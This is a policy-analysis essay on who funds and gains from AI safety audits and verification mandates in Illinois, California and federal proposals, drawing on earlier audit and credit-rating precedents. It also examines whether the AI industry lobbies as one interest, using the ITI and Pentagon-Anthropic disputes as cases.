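| Kind of firm | Example | Who pays it | Does it take money from those it judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluator | METR | donors | not for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits |
| Commercial tester | Irregular | labs and investors | yes |
| Accounting firm | PwC | the companies it audits | yes |
| Compliance-software vendor | Airia | companies that have to comply | yes, but it mostly helps customers prepare for somebody else's judgement |
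| Insurer | AI Underwriting Company | policyholders | yes, but it loses money if it misjudges them |

METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is deceiving people, both began as non-profits that relied on donors. This lets an evaluator avoid taking the labs' money, but can leave it dependent on one or two foundations. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that the non-profit, which runs AI benchmarks, has received more than $34 million since March 2025 from one donor, the philanthropic fund Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026.

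Non-profits can take money from the labs too. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's best-known mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI didn't publicly disclose the funding until OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark in December 2024.

Irregular sells security testing to labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and raised $80 million in 2025. Its investors need its sales to grow, and a legal mandate for such testing would help.

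Insurers could create demand for audits without any new law. For *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) interviewed Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage expects insurers may refuse to cover a lab, or a company that depends on AI, unless an auditor has examined the models. He thinks investors and large customers may also ask for audits. Kahn adds that a publicly listed lab could face shareholder lawsuits if it had hired no auditors and its models then did serious harm. Anthropic has faced this risk since its November listing.

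### What the laws make companies buy

Illinois has the strongest mandate so far, requiring annual audits of the largest developers from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the lab chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm with no AI scientists on staff can qualify if it has contracted with outside ones.

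The auditor reports on whether the lab has substantially complied with the law, lists any important deviations, and assesses the lab's internal controls. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the lab can require it to read them on site and forbid note-taking. The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and security details.

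The audit only checks procedures, so a lab could pass by carefully following a weak safety framework. The work therefore suits accounting firms, which routinely check internal controls, better than it suits METR. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and accounting firms do much of that work.

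The size of the Illinois market also depends on enforcement. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and a thorough audit could cost more than the maximum penalty.

Two new California laws set up institutions for an AI audit market but do not require anyone to buy an audit. Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system for selecting and regulating independent verification organisations by January 2028, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. CIO Dive quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, who expects the laws to lead to "more required or expected audits".

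California legislators have tried several times to require audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists three bills that had an audit requirement and later lost it, among them SB 53. Newsom vetoed another bill that had once contained such a requirement.

Under the federal FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would judge whether the very largest developers' safeguards are adequate, which is harder than checking whether a lab followed its own plan. An earlier draft would have given verifiers more clients. Broadband Breakfast reported in June that the draft required all frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to use a licensed auditor every six months. The draft's audit rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, which would have made it risky to build a company around them.

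The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so an auditor has little protection if a company loses interest.

### Fathom and the verification model

Fathom, a non-profit founded in 2024, did more than any other organisation to promote independent verification organisations. It sponsored SB 813 in California and welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to create "a competitive market of independent verifiers" (Fathom, 2026). Under Fathom's model, government sets the level of safety it wants, and licensed organisations compete to develop better tests of whether companies reach it. Government can revoke the licence of any organisation whose work proves unreliable.

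Fathom wanted states to copy one another. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman called the California bill a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal", in an article excerpted in the California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*. TechNet, a technology trade association, told California legislators that Ohio was already considering its own version of the bill and that Connecticut was considering a pilot programme.

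Early proposals for private oversight gave labs a strong reason to take part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that developers could volunteer for oversight by a private body and in return receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Dean Ball was a Fathom fellow at the time, though he said the views were his own. An early version of SB 813 offered a similar exchange. If a certified model hurt someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

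That presumption could have been worth much more to a lab than an audit costs. Suppose a lab expects to pay $50 million a year in damages and the presumption would cut this by 40 percent. The lab would save $20 million, so it would pay a verifier up to that amount for the certificate. Both firms would gain at the expense of injured people who could no longer win their cases. Supporters would answer that verification might prevent some of the injuries.

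California's legislators dropped the presumption. By July 2026, an audit would be only relevant, not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit under the bill. The change made the bill less attractive to labs and reduced what a verifier could charge for a voluntary certificate. The final Senate vote was 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

Fathom looks much more like a Baptist than a bootlegger. Cause IQ's *Fathom Ai*, which summarises Fathom's tax filing, shows revenue of $12.1 million in 2024, nearly all from contributions and none from selling services. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that philanthropists fund the organisation and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier labs. Fathom would gain influence, and perhaps more donations, if the model spread, but the filing shows no verification business that would profit. Fathom also asked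 Congress to give the government more ways to make labs fix problems early, which a group working for the labs would be unlikely to do.

### How much an audit mandate is worth

Published estimates of the market vary widely. Gartner forecast in 2026 that spending on AI governance platforms, software that helps companies keep track of their AI, would pass $1 billion by 2030. Forrester had earlier forecast that spending on AI governance software would reach $15.8 billion in 2030. The two firms probably counted different products, and both sell research to the vendors and buyers in this market, so neither has much reason to call it small. The British government, which was trying to promote the industry, estimated in 2024 that 524 companies supplied AI assurance in the UK and added about £1 billion to the economy.

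None of these figures is an estimate of what lab audits alone would be worth. A rough calculation is easy, though:

yearly market = number of companies that must buy × fee each pays

AVERI's budget gives a rough idea of audit fees. AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and other costs over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, a team of ten working all year on one lab would cost about $4.6 million. Many audits would need less time, and a very intrusive one would need more.

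| Invented mandate | Companies covered | Fee each | Yearly market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic audit of frontier labs | 8 | $2m | $16m |
| Very strict audit of frontier labs | 8 | $20m | $160m |
| Basic audit of companies that use AI in hiring or lending | 20,000 | $50,000 | $1bn |

Even if lab audits cost ten times as much, their market would be less than a sixth the size of the broad one. An accounting firm or software vendor hoping to profit from AI rules should therefore care more about how many companies a law covers than about how strict it is. California has considered broader bills. AB 1018 would have required outside audits for developers of systems that help make important decisions about people, and two other bills would have required yearly audits of companion chatbots.

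A specialist tester with 30 employees would rather have a strict rule for eight labs, because it couldn't serve 20,000 customers and a $50,000 audit wouldn't pay for its scientists. Firms that sell compliance therefore disagree about which rules are best for business, much as labs and chipmakers do.

Vendors can also try to widen the market without changing the law. Airia sells software for managing AI. Its *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026) acknowledges that the Illinois law directly covers only a few developers, but warns companies that only use AI not to assume they are unaffected. In another post, Airia says the duties "will flow downstream through contracts and procurement" and that organisations need systems that automatically produce audit documents. Its prediction could be right, since a lab may ask its customers for information, but the law doesn't require a bank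 that uses Claude to buy anything. Law firms have a similar incentive, and Cooley ends its guide to the Illinois law by promoting its experience with new kinds of audit.

### What earlier mandates did

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 required the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and outside auditors to check that assessment. Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and found that they had spent an average of $4.36 million on the first year of compliance.

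| Where the money went | Average per company |
|---|---|
| The companies' own staff and other internal costs | $1.34m |
| Outside consultants, software and other vendors | $1.72m |
| Extra fees to auditors | $1.30m |

The surveyed companies paid these bills and wanted lighter rules, so they may have overstated the costs. But if the proportions are about right, the firms that helped companies prepare for the audit earned more than the auditors did. Airia and Cooley could be in a similar position with AI.

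Later changes also limited the auditors' gain. Regulators adopted a lighter auditing standard in 2007, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's check. The 2002 law itself stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, so it had a strong reason not to upset its client.

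Credit ratings are a more worrying precedent. From 1975, American financial rules relied on ratings from government-recognised agencies, so bond issuers needed ratings to reach many investors. The issuers chose and paid the agencies. Before the 2008 crisis, a bank could ask several agencies about the same mortgage security and hire the one that promised the best grade. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

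Bad models of the housing market also contributed to those ratings, so the fees don't explain all of the failure. But the agencies kept collecting fees while their ratings were wrong, and investors bore most of the losses.

### When the lab pays the auditor

This problem could be worse in AI audits because there are so few clients. A specialist firm that audits four labs for equal fees loses a quarter of its revenue if one of them leaves. The Illinois law forbids payment that depends on the result of an audit, but its audit section doesn't stop a lab from hiring a different auditor the next year.

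Losing a $5 million audit might matter little to a large accounting firm, but the firm may have other business with the lab. PwC, for example, agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT to its clients. Illinois bars an auditor from having a "financial interest" in the lab it audits, but the term isn't in the law's list of definitions, so a court might have to decide whether a reselling agreement counts.

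*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which private regulators check AI companies. Each regulator first decides whether to spend money on good tests, and the AI companies see that choice before deciding how safely to behave. If the government pays every regulator the same amount and can't tell good ones from bad, the bad ones earn more because they spend less on tests.

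Paying regulators only when they catch a company behaving unsafely doesn't solve this. Once a regulator has good tests, companies start behaving safely, so it catches nobody and can't recover what it spent. Bova and his co-authors recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found.

In a simplified version of this idea, careful testing is worth the money to a verifier if

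q × M > k

where k is the extra cost of careful testing, q is the chance that somebody discovers a careless verifier's mistake, and M is what the verifier then loses. Suppose careful testing costs an extra $2 million. If the verifier would lose only its $5 million fee, the chance of discovery has to be above 40 percent. If it would also lose its licence and $20 million of future profit, a chance of 8 percent is enough.

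This is a good argument for revocable licences like those in the FRONTIER Act, but the argument depends on somebody finding the mistakes. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could go for years without anything going wrong. The government would have to repeat some of the tests itself, which would require the same scarce experts. It might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three verifiers existed and every large lab was required by law to use one.

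### Taking the choice away from the lab

Another remedy is for a regulator to assign the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

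The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't be sure how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. A measurement of smoke is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors, and AI doesn't have many. After the 2008 crisis, Congress considered having a public board choose which agencies rate some securities, but it ordered a study instead, and issuers still choose their own agencies.

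Labs could instead pay a levy into a common fund that pays the evaluators. In a policy framework released in June 2026, Anthropic suggested funding evaluators through a pool or the government and exploring a licensing system for them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators could publish most of their concerns, including complaints about how the lab had treated them. A lab that wanted a friendly auditor would have little reason to ask for this. With a levy, evaluators would no longer depend on a lab's goodwill, but they would depend on whoever controls the fund.

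The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a lab within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a lab that had employed them in the previous 12 months, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). But labs employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models, and Kahn notes that labs often outbid auditors for them. Brundage proposes teams that combine several fields, with an accountant, a cybersecurity tester and an academic working together.

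A lenient auditor would charge a lab less and be less likely to embarrass it, but an insurer or a large customer would learn to ignore the result. Cooley warns that regulators and people suing the lab could use a thorough report as a guide to its failings. A lab that only wants to satisfy the law therefore has reason to prefer an easy audit, while one that needs to convince a sceptical insurer might pay more for a demanding one.

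### Have the auditors lobbied?

There is little public evidence that auditors lobbied for these mandates. No auditor was among the three groups that supported AB 1405 in July 2025. One supporter, Oakland Privacy, expected people to "pivot to fill the void" once the law created a market. Another, TechEquity Action, welcomed a new profession with good jobs.

Of the ten organisations listed in favour of SB 813 a year later, the only clear commercial supporter was Eticas, which audits algorithms. No accounting firm was listed. The list also makes support look slightly broader than it was, because it names both Fathom and Meridian Governance, the separate organisation Fathom uses for lobbying.

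Accountants may still have had some influence. The July 2026 version of SB 813 reserved one of seven seats on a new standards commission for a practising public accountant with experience of checking AI systems. It also required the commission to consider standards from professional accountancy bodies. The committee attributed these amendments to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders. The amendments would have benefited accountants, because a profession that helps write a standard can make its own qualifications part of it. But legislators removed the commission from the bill before passing it.

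The AI Underwriting Company is the best example of a business that has paid for advocacy it could profit from. It donated to AVERI, which campaigns for audits but doesn't perform them. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer could use audits to check whether companies follow the standards it writes. AVERI also took money from Fathom, Coefficient Giving and people who work at frontier labs, so the insurer is unlikely to control what AVERI says. An insurer also has a reason to want accurate audits, because it pays when an audit misses a problem.

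Technology trade groups have lobbied much more visibly, and against the mandates. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standards and professional discipline. SB 813 was meant to supply both, yet TechNet opposed it and the Chamber opposed it unless amended. Their objections included conflicts with other states' rules and the difficulty of finding seven people who understood every use of AI. Still, their position suggests that a shortage of good auditors wasn't their only reason for resisting audits.

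Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law, saw no such shortage. He said in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) that small specialist firms and the big international accounting firms could both do the work. The two sides had opposite incentives when judging the auditors' abilities, and no one has yet completed an audit under the Illinois law that could settle the question.

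### Safety products from companies with other businesses

Some of the companies best placed to sell safety already sell something else. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer filters and monitoring tools to customers who run models on their clouds. Nvidia publishes free software, including NeMo Guardrails and OpenShell, that restricts what a company's AI agents can do. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as changing files or sending messages.)

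Nvidia doesn't need to charge for this software to profit from it. If businesses trust agents more, they will use more of them, and every agent needs computing power. The checks can also need computing power. Suppose a law required a second model to approve everything an agent does, and that model used 15 percent as much computing power as the agent. A company that spends $1 million a year running agents would spend another $150,000 on approvals, part of which would go towards Nvidia's chips.

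A rule of this kind could be worth more to Nvidia than all lab audits are to auditors. Nvidia's revenue was $82 billion in a single quarter of 2026, and one percent of that is $820 million. The very strict audits in the earlier example would bring auditors $160 million a year from all eight labs combined.

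## Whether the AI industry has one interest

Labs, chipmakers, clouds, deployers and auditors rarely all gain from the same rule. People who study lobbying still tend to write about "the AI industry" or "Big Tech" as one group, and they have some good reasons to.

### What the companies share

Nearly every company in the supply chain earns more when customers use more AI, so a rule that sharply reduced that use would cost Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI money. Every company in the chain except the auditors would also prefer fewer inspections.

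Labs and deployers also share an interest in weak liability, even though they disagree about who should pay. Suppose courts award $100 million a year for harm done by AI, of which labs pay $40 million and deployers $60 million. A law that halved all damages would save the labs $20 million and the deployers $30 million. They therefore have a reason to lobby together for lower damages. Shared ownership strengthens this common interest, since Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic that lose value when it does badly.

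Industry also accounts for most of the lobbying on AI. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, cite a count in which industry organisations hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. In Brussels, 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year were with industry. Lawmakers who hear mostly from companies may discuss the companies' questions, such as whether a rule will slow innovation, and never consider who compensates people harmed by AI, which political scientists call agenda-setting. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the biggest channel of influence by far was "industry consensus", because governments tend to defer to it. That gives companies a reason to appear united even when they disagree.

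Competitors sometimes make the same argument without an association to coordinate them. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, note that OpenAI called methods for evaluating AI risks "nascent" in 2023 and wanted government to help develop them. A year later, Anthropic cited the same immaturity in response to California's SB 1047, as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that such reasoning directs regulators towards voluntary standards that the companies control, though they accept that the safety techniques may still protect people. The argument about immaturity may also be correct, since a young science is a poor basis for detailed rules. The two labs also took opposite positions in 2025, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI lobbied against it.

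### Three studies of capture

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities and think tanks. The interviewees explained which companies were trying to influence AI policy, what those companies wanted, and how they tried to get it. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

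Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it mattered. One said developers weren't trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they hadn't yet turned their models into successful products. The other said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The argument about training costs has held up better, because developers have since found plenty of customers. By March 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $19 billion a year, according to The News International's *AI rivalry*.

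A former congressional staffer said large companies may support rules that turn their existing practices into law, so that competitors have to match them. Anthropic's position on SB 53 fits this description well. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

Wei and colleagues defined industry broadly, as eight groups that included developers, deployers, clouds, hardware companies and venture capitalists. Their method could detect disagreement within the industry, and one interviewee warned against treating it as "monolithic". But the experts they interviewed were describing other people's motives, and the published counts show only how many interviews mentioned each group, not what the group wanted from a particular rule.

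Birhane and colleagues studied news coverage instead. They listed 27 patterns of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down risks, then searched for them in 100 articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion group. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, which took place between 2023 and 2025.

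Birhane and colleagues found 249 cases. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of the articles, followed closely by complaints about red tape. How often a pattern appeared depended heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers had shared and in 3 percent of those from Reuters. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, so the final figure of 249 reflects a good deal of judgement. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

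The paper's unit of analysis is "Big AI", a handful of large companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google's parent Alphabet and Nvidia. On export controls, this groups DeepSeek, which needs chips, with Nvidia, which wants to sell them, and Anthropic, which wants to stop the sale. The form that readers filled in for each article had no field for which company was involved or whether it supported the rule. If Nvidia lobbied against a bill and Anthropic lobbied for it, the form would record lobbying in both cases. The list of patterns does distinguish big companies from small ones, since one pattern is big companies recruiting small ones to oppose a policy.

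*AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that organisations with economic or political power could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. It explores the harms this would cause and criticises some proposals for preventing it. This is much closer to the bootlegger story than to the fear of weak rules that most of the interviewees had. The paper's definition is based on power, so any large company in the supply chain could qualify. Its argument doesn't depend on finding out which rules each powerful organisation wants.

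| Study | Who counts as industry | Evidence | Could it detect disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | eight groups, from developers to venture capitalists | 17 interviews | partly, through experts' descriptions |
| Birhane and colleagues | a handful of large companies | 100 news articles | no, because it recorded tactics and not positions |
| *AI safety and regulatory capture* | any organisation with economic or political power | argument | no, because it doesn't compare firms |

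Comments to federal agencies would be a better place to look for disagreement, because companies write them in their own names. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, with businesses and trade groups in separate categories. It found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Researchers could use the same comments to record which companies supported each proposal and how often a trade group's comments differed from its members'.

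### Anthropic leaves its trade association

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a Washington trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple. In early September 2026, ITI asked the House and Senate armed services committees to remove the three export-control bills from the annual defence bill. Anthropic, which supported all three, quit the association, as Axios' *Scoop* reported.

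An ITI spokesperson said Anthropic had left because of "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership" against the bills, and that "our membership is aligned". ITI had sent its letter while Anthropic was still a member, so "broad consensus" can't have meant that every member agreed. The claim that members were aligned became more accurate after Anthropic, the only member known to disagree, left.

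An association's staff or the members who care most usually write the first draft of its position. Other members' lobbyists then comment on it, and the staff look for wording that few members will oppose. Companies with no stake have little reason to object, particularly if they will want support on their own issues later. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that larger companies had more control over decisions about these positions.

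Consider an invented association with ten members, which has to decide whether to oppose a ban on exporting chips.

| Members | Gain from the ban | What they tell the association |
|---|---|---|
| One chipmaker | −$2bn | oppose it |
| Six software companies | nothing | no objection |
| Two clouds | +$30m each | nothing, because they buy from the chipmaker |
| One lab | +$100m | support it |

Three members would gain from the ban and only one would lose. But only the lab objects to the association's letter against the ban, so the association can truthfully report that nine of its ten members went along with it. The letter leaves out the lab's view, outsiders never learn the clouds' view, and the six software companies appear to oppose a ban they don't care about.

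It is hard to say whether any real members of ITI were in the same position as those clouds. Amazon reportedly backed the GAIN AI Act in private in 2025, but that act would have given it priority for chips, which the 2026 bills didn't do. Google and OpenAI compete with Chinese labs, so they would probably gain something if those labs had fewer chips. But Google also designs its own chips, which export controls can cover, and OpenAI depends on Nvidia's chips and had taken its investment. Both may have sincerely opposed the bills, but ITI's statement is weak evidence that they did.

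A small company in Anthropic's position might have stayed in the association, because Anthropic can pay its own lobbyists, while a start-up may have no other representation in Washington. Small members are therefore the least likely to reveal a disagreement by leaving.

### Two mistakes about capture

Treating the industry as one interest leads to two opposite mistakes. One is to call a rule captured because some firm supports it.

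The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in Yandle's story, and a critic of the chip bills could cast Anthropic as the bootlegger, since it supports the bills and would probably gain from them. But Nvidia gains if the bills fail, so if one firm's support were enough to prove capture, Congress would be captured whether it passed the bills or rejected them. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for a similar point, that a rule isn't captured just because it matches one group's wishes. A critic would also have to show that Anthropic's influence changed the bills and that the public is worse off as a result. The conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass also support the bills, so they might well have got as far without Anthropic.

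The theory behind this mistake works best when a rule's costs are spread across many people. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that technology laws tend to favour big incumbents, because a few companies each gain a lot from shaping a rule while the public hardly notices the cost. With AI, much of the cost often falls on another very large company. Nvidia noticed what the chip bills would cost and could afford to fight them, so the usual reason to expect the companies that gain from a rule to win is much weaker.

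**A firm can capture a rule even if most of the industry opposes it.** Suppose 99 out of 100 companies oppose a law requiring a particular safety device in every data centre, and the remaining company holds the patent on the device and wrote the clause. A survey would show 99 percent opposition, even though one firm had captured the law.

Capture can also happen through widespread industry opposition. Companies that fail to stop a law can still weaken its details or its enforcement, as Birhane and colleagues say they did with Europe's Code of Practice. If companies defeat a rule that would have protected the public, the absence of the rule may itself be the result of capture, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared this. Someone who looks only for firms that support a rule would miss these kinds of capture.

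### Testing one firm and one rule

Both mistakes are easier to avoid if you examine one firm and one rule at a time.

1. Name the rule, down to the clause that costs somebody money.
2. Name the alternative, meaning what would probably happen without it.
3. Name the firm and list where its revenue comes from, including large stakes in other companies.
4. Predict whether the firm would gain, and so whether it should support the rule. Write this down before looking at what the firm did.
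5. Compare the prediction with the record, giving more weight to what the firm did in its own name, or paid for, than to what its trade association said.

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is a useful test of whether the AI industry has one interest, because it imposed a large cost on one lab and offered its competitors an obvious benefit. The dispute was about military purchasing, not a safety law. According to Reuters' *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* (2026), the Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models, and Anthropic refused to let Claude power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

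The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to The News International, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said companies with government contracts would then have to stop using Anthropic's products, even for their other work.

ITI wrote to Hegseth on 4 March, months before Anthropic left the association. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon AI safeguards clash* quotes ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, as arguing that the Pentagon should keep negotiating or choose another supplier through the usual channels. If the Pentagon had chosen another supplier, Anthropic would have lost its military work but kept its sales to contractors.

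Businesses provided about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. If, hypothetically, a tenth of that business revenue came from government contractors, the designation put about $1.5 billion a year at risk. Amazon rented computing power to Anthropic, supplied Claude to the government for classified work and owned part of the company. Nvidia was also an investor, but it sells chips for competing models as well. OpenAI could expect to win some of the customers that Anthropic lost.

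| Firm | Prediction | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | oppose | said it would go to court |
| Amazon | oppose | its chief executive discussed the dispute with Anthropic's; ITI objected |
| Nvidia | oppose mildly | ITI objected |
| OpenAI | support, or say nothing | opposed it publicly |

The predictions for Amazon and Nvidia fit the record only loosely, because much of the evidence is a letter from their association. The prediction for OpenAI was wrong. OpenAI had just made its own classified deal with the Pentagon, and the State Department was switching to its models, but Connie LaRossa, who works on national security policy at OpenAI, said the company was trying to get the designation removed.

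She also said OpenAI's limits on military use were the same as Anthropic's, which suggests what the prediction left out. A firm should oppose a measure against its competitor if

Δp × L > S

where S is the business it would win from the competitor, L is what the same measure would cost the firm itself, and Δp is how much the precedent raises the chance of that happening. Suppose OpenAI would win $500 million of business from contractors and lose $10 billion if the Pentagon designated it too. It should oppose the designation if the precedent raises that risk by more than 5 percentage points.

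This explanation resembles Forlini's explanation of why OpenAI signed the open-weights letter in July. It was also found after the prediction failed, so it does not deserve much confidence until it correctly predicts something new. It would be more convincing if OpenAI defended a competitor with different limits from its own. OpenAI also gave up little by opposing the designation, since it could criticise the designation in public and still accept the customers it produced.

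### When "industry" is good enough

A rough way to decide whether to speak of one industry is to ask how much the firms' gains and losses cancel out. If gᵢ is the gain to firm i, with losses counted as negative,

agreement = |Σgᵢ| / Σ|gᵢ|

The numerator is the industry's net gain or loss. The denominator adds up the size of each firm's gain or loss, counting both as positive. A score of 1 means that all the affected firms gain or all of them lose, and a score near 0 means that they mostly take money from each other. The table uses the invented figures from earlier for a ban on an open model and for liability, and treats each group as one firm.

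| Measure | Gains and losses | Industry total | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve all damages | labs +$20m; deployers +$30m | +$50m | 1 |
| Ban the open model | lab +$40m; computing firms −$24m; hosts and integrators −$11m | +$5m | 0.07 |
| Move $20m of damages from labs to deployers | labs +$20m; deployers −$20m | nothing | 0 |

Saying that "the industry" gains $5 million from the ban would be true but quite misleading, because two of the three groups together lose much more than that. Nobody has exact figures for a real rule, but it is often possible to tell whether the large amounts are all gains or all losses.

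They seem to have done so in the Pentagon dispute. Most big technology companies sell to the government, so a power to exclude a supplier over a contract dispute was a risk to nearly all of them. Even the competitor with the most to gain spoke against using it. A federal appeals court later ruled that the Pentagon had a sufficient basis for its decision. Another association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, responded on behalf of the "tech industry" (Jones 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). That description was fairer here than it would have been for the chip bills earlier the same month. Anthropic also had support from outside the industry. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who urged the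 full court to rehear the case.

The aggregate is also good enough for questions that don't depend on what the companies want, such as whether they get more meetings with officials than consumer groups do. Nvidia and Anthropic both take up a legislator's time, even if they disagree about policy.

AI companies can agree on one clause of a bill and disagree on another. If a bill halved damages and moved some of the remainder from labs to deployers, both groups would support the cut but disagree about the shift. A joint letter from their associations would probably mention only the cut, while the labs and deployers sent their own lobbyists to argue about who should pay the rest.
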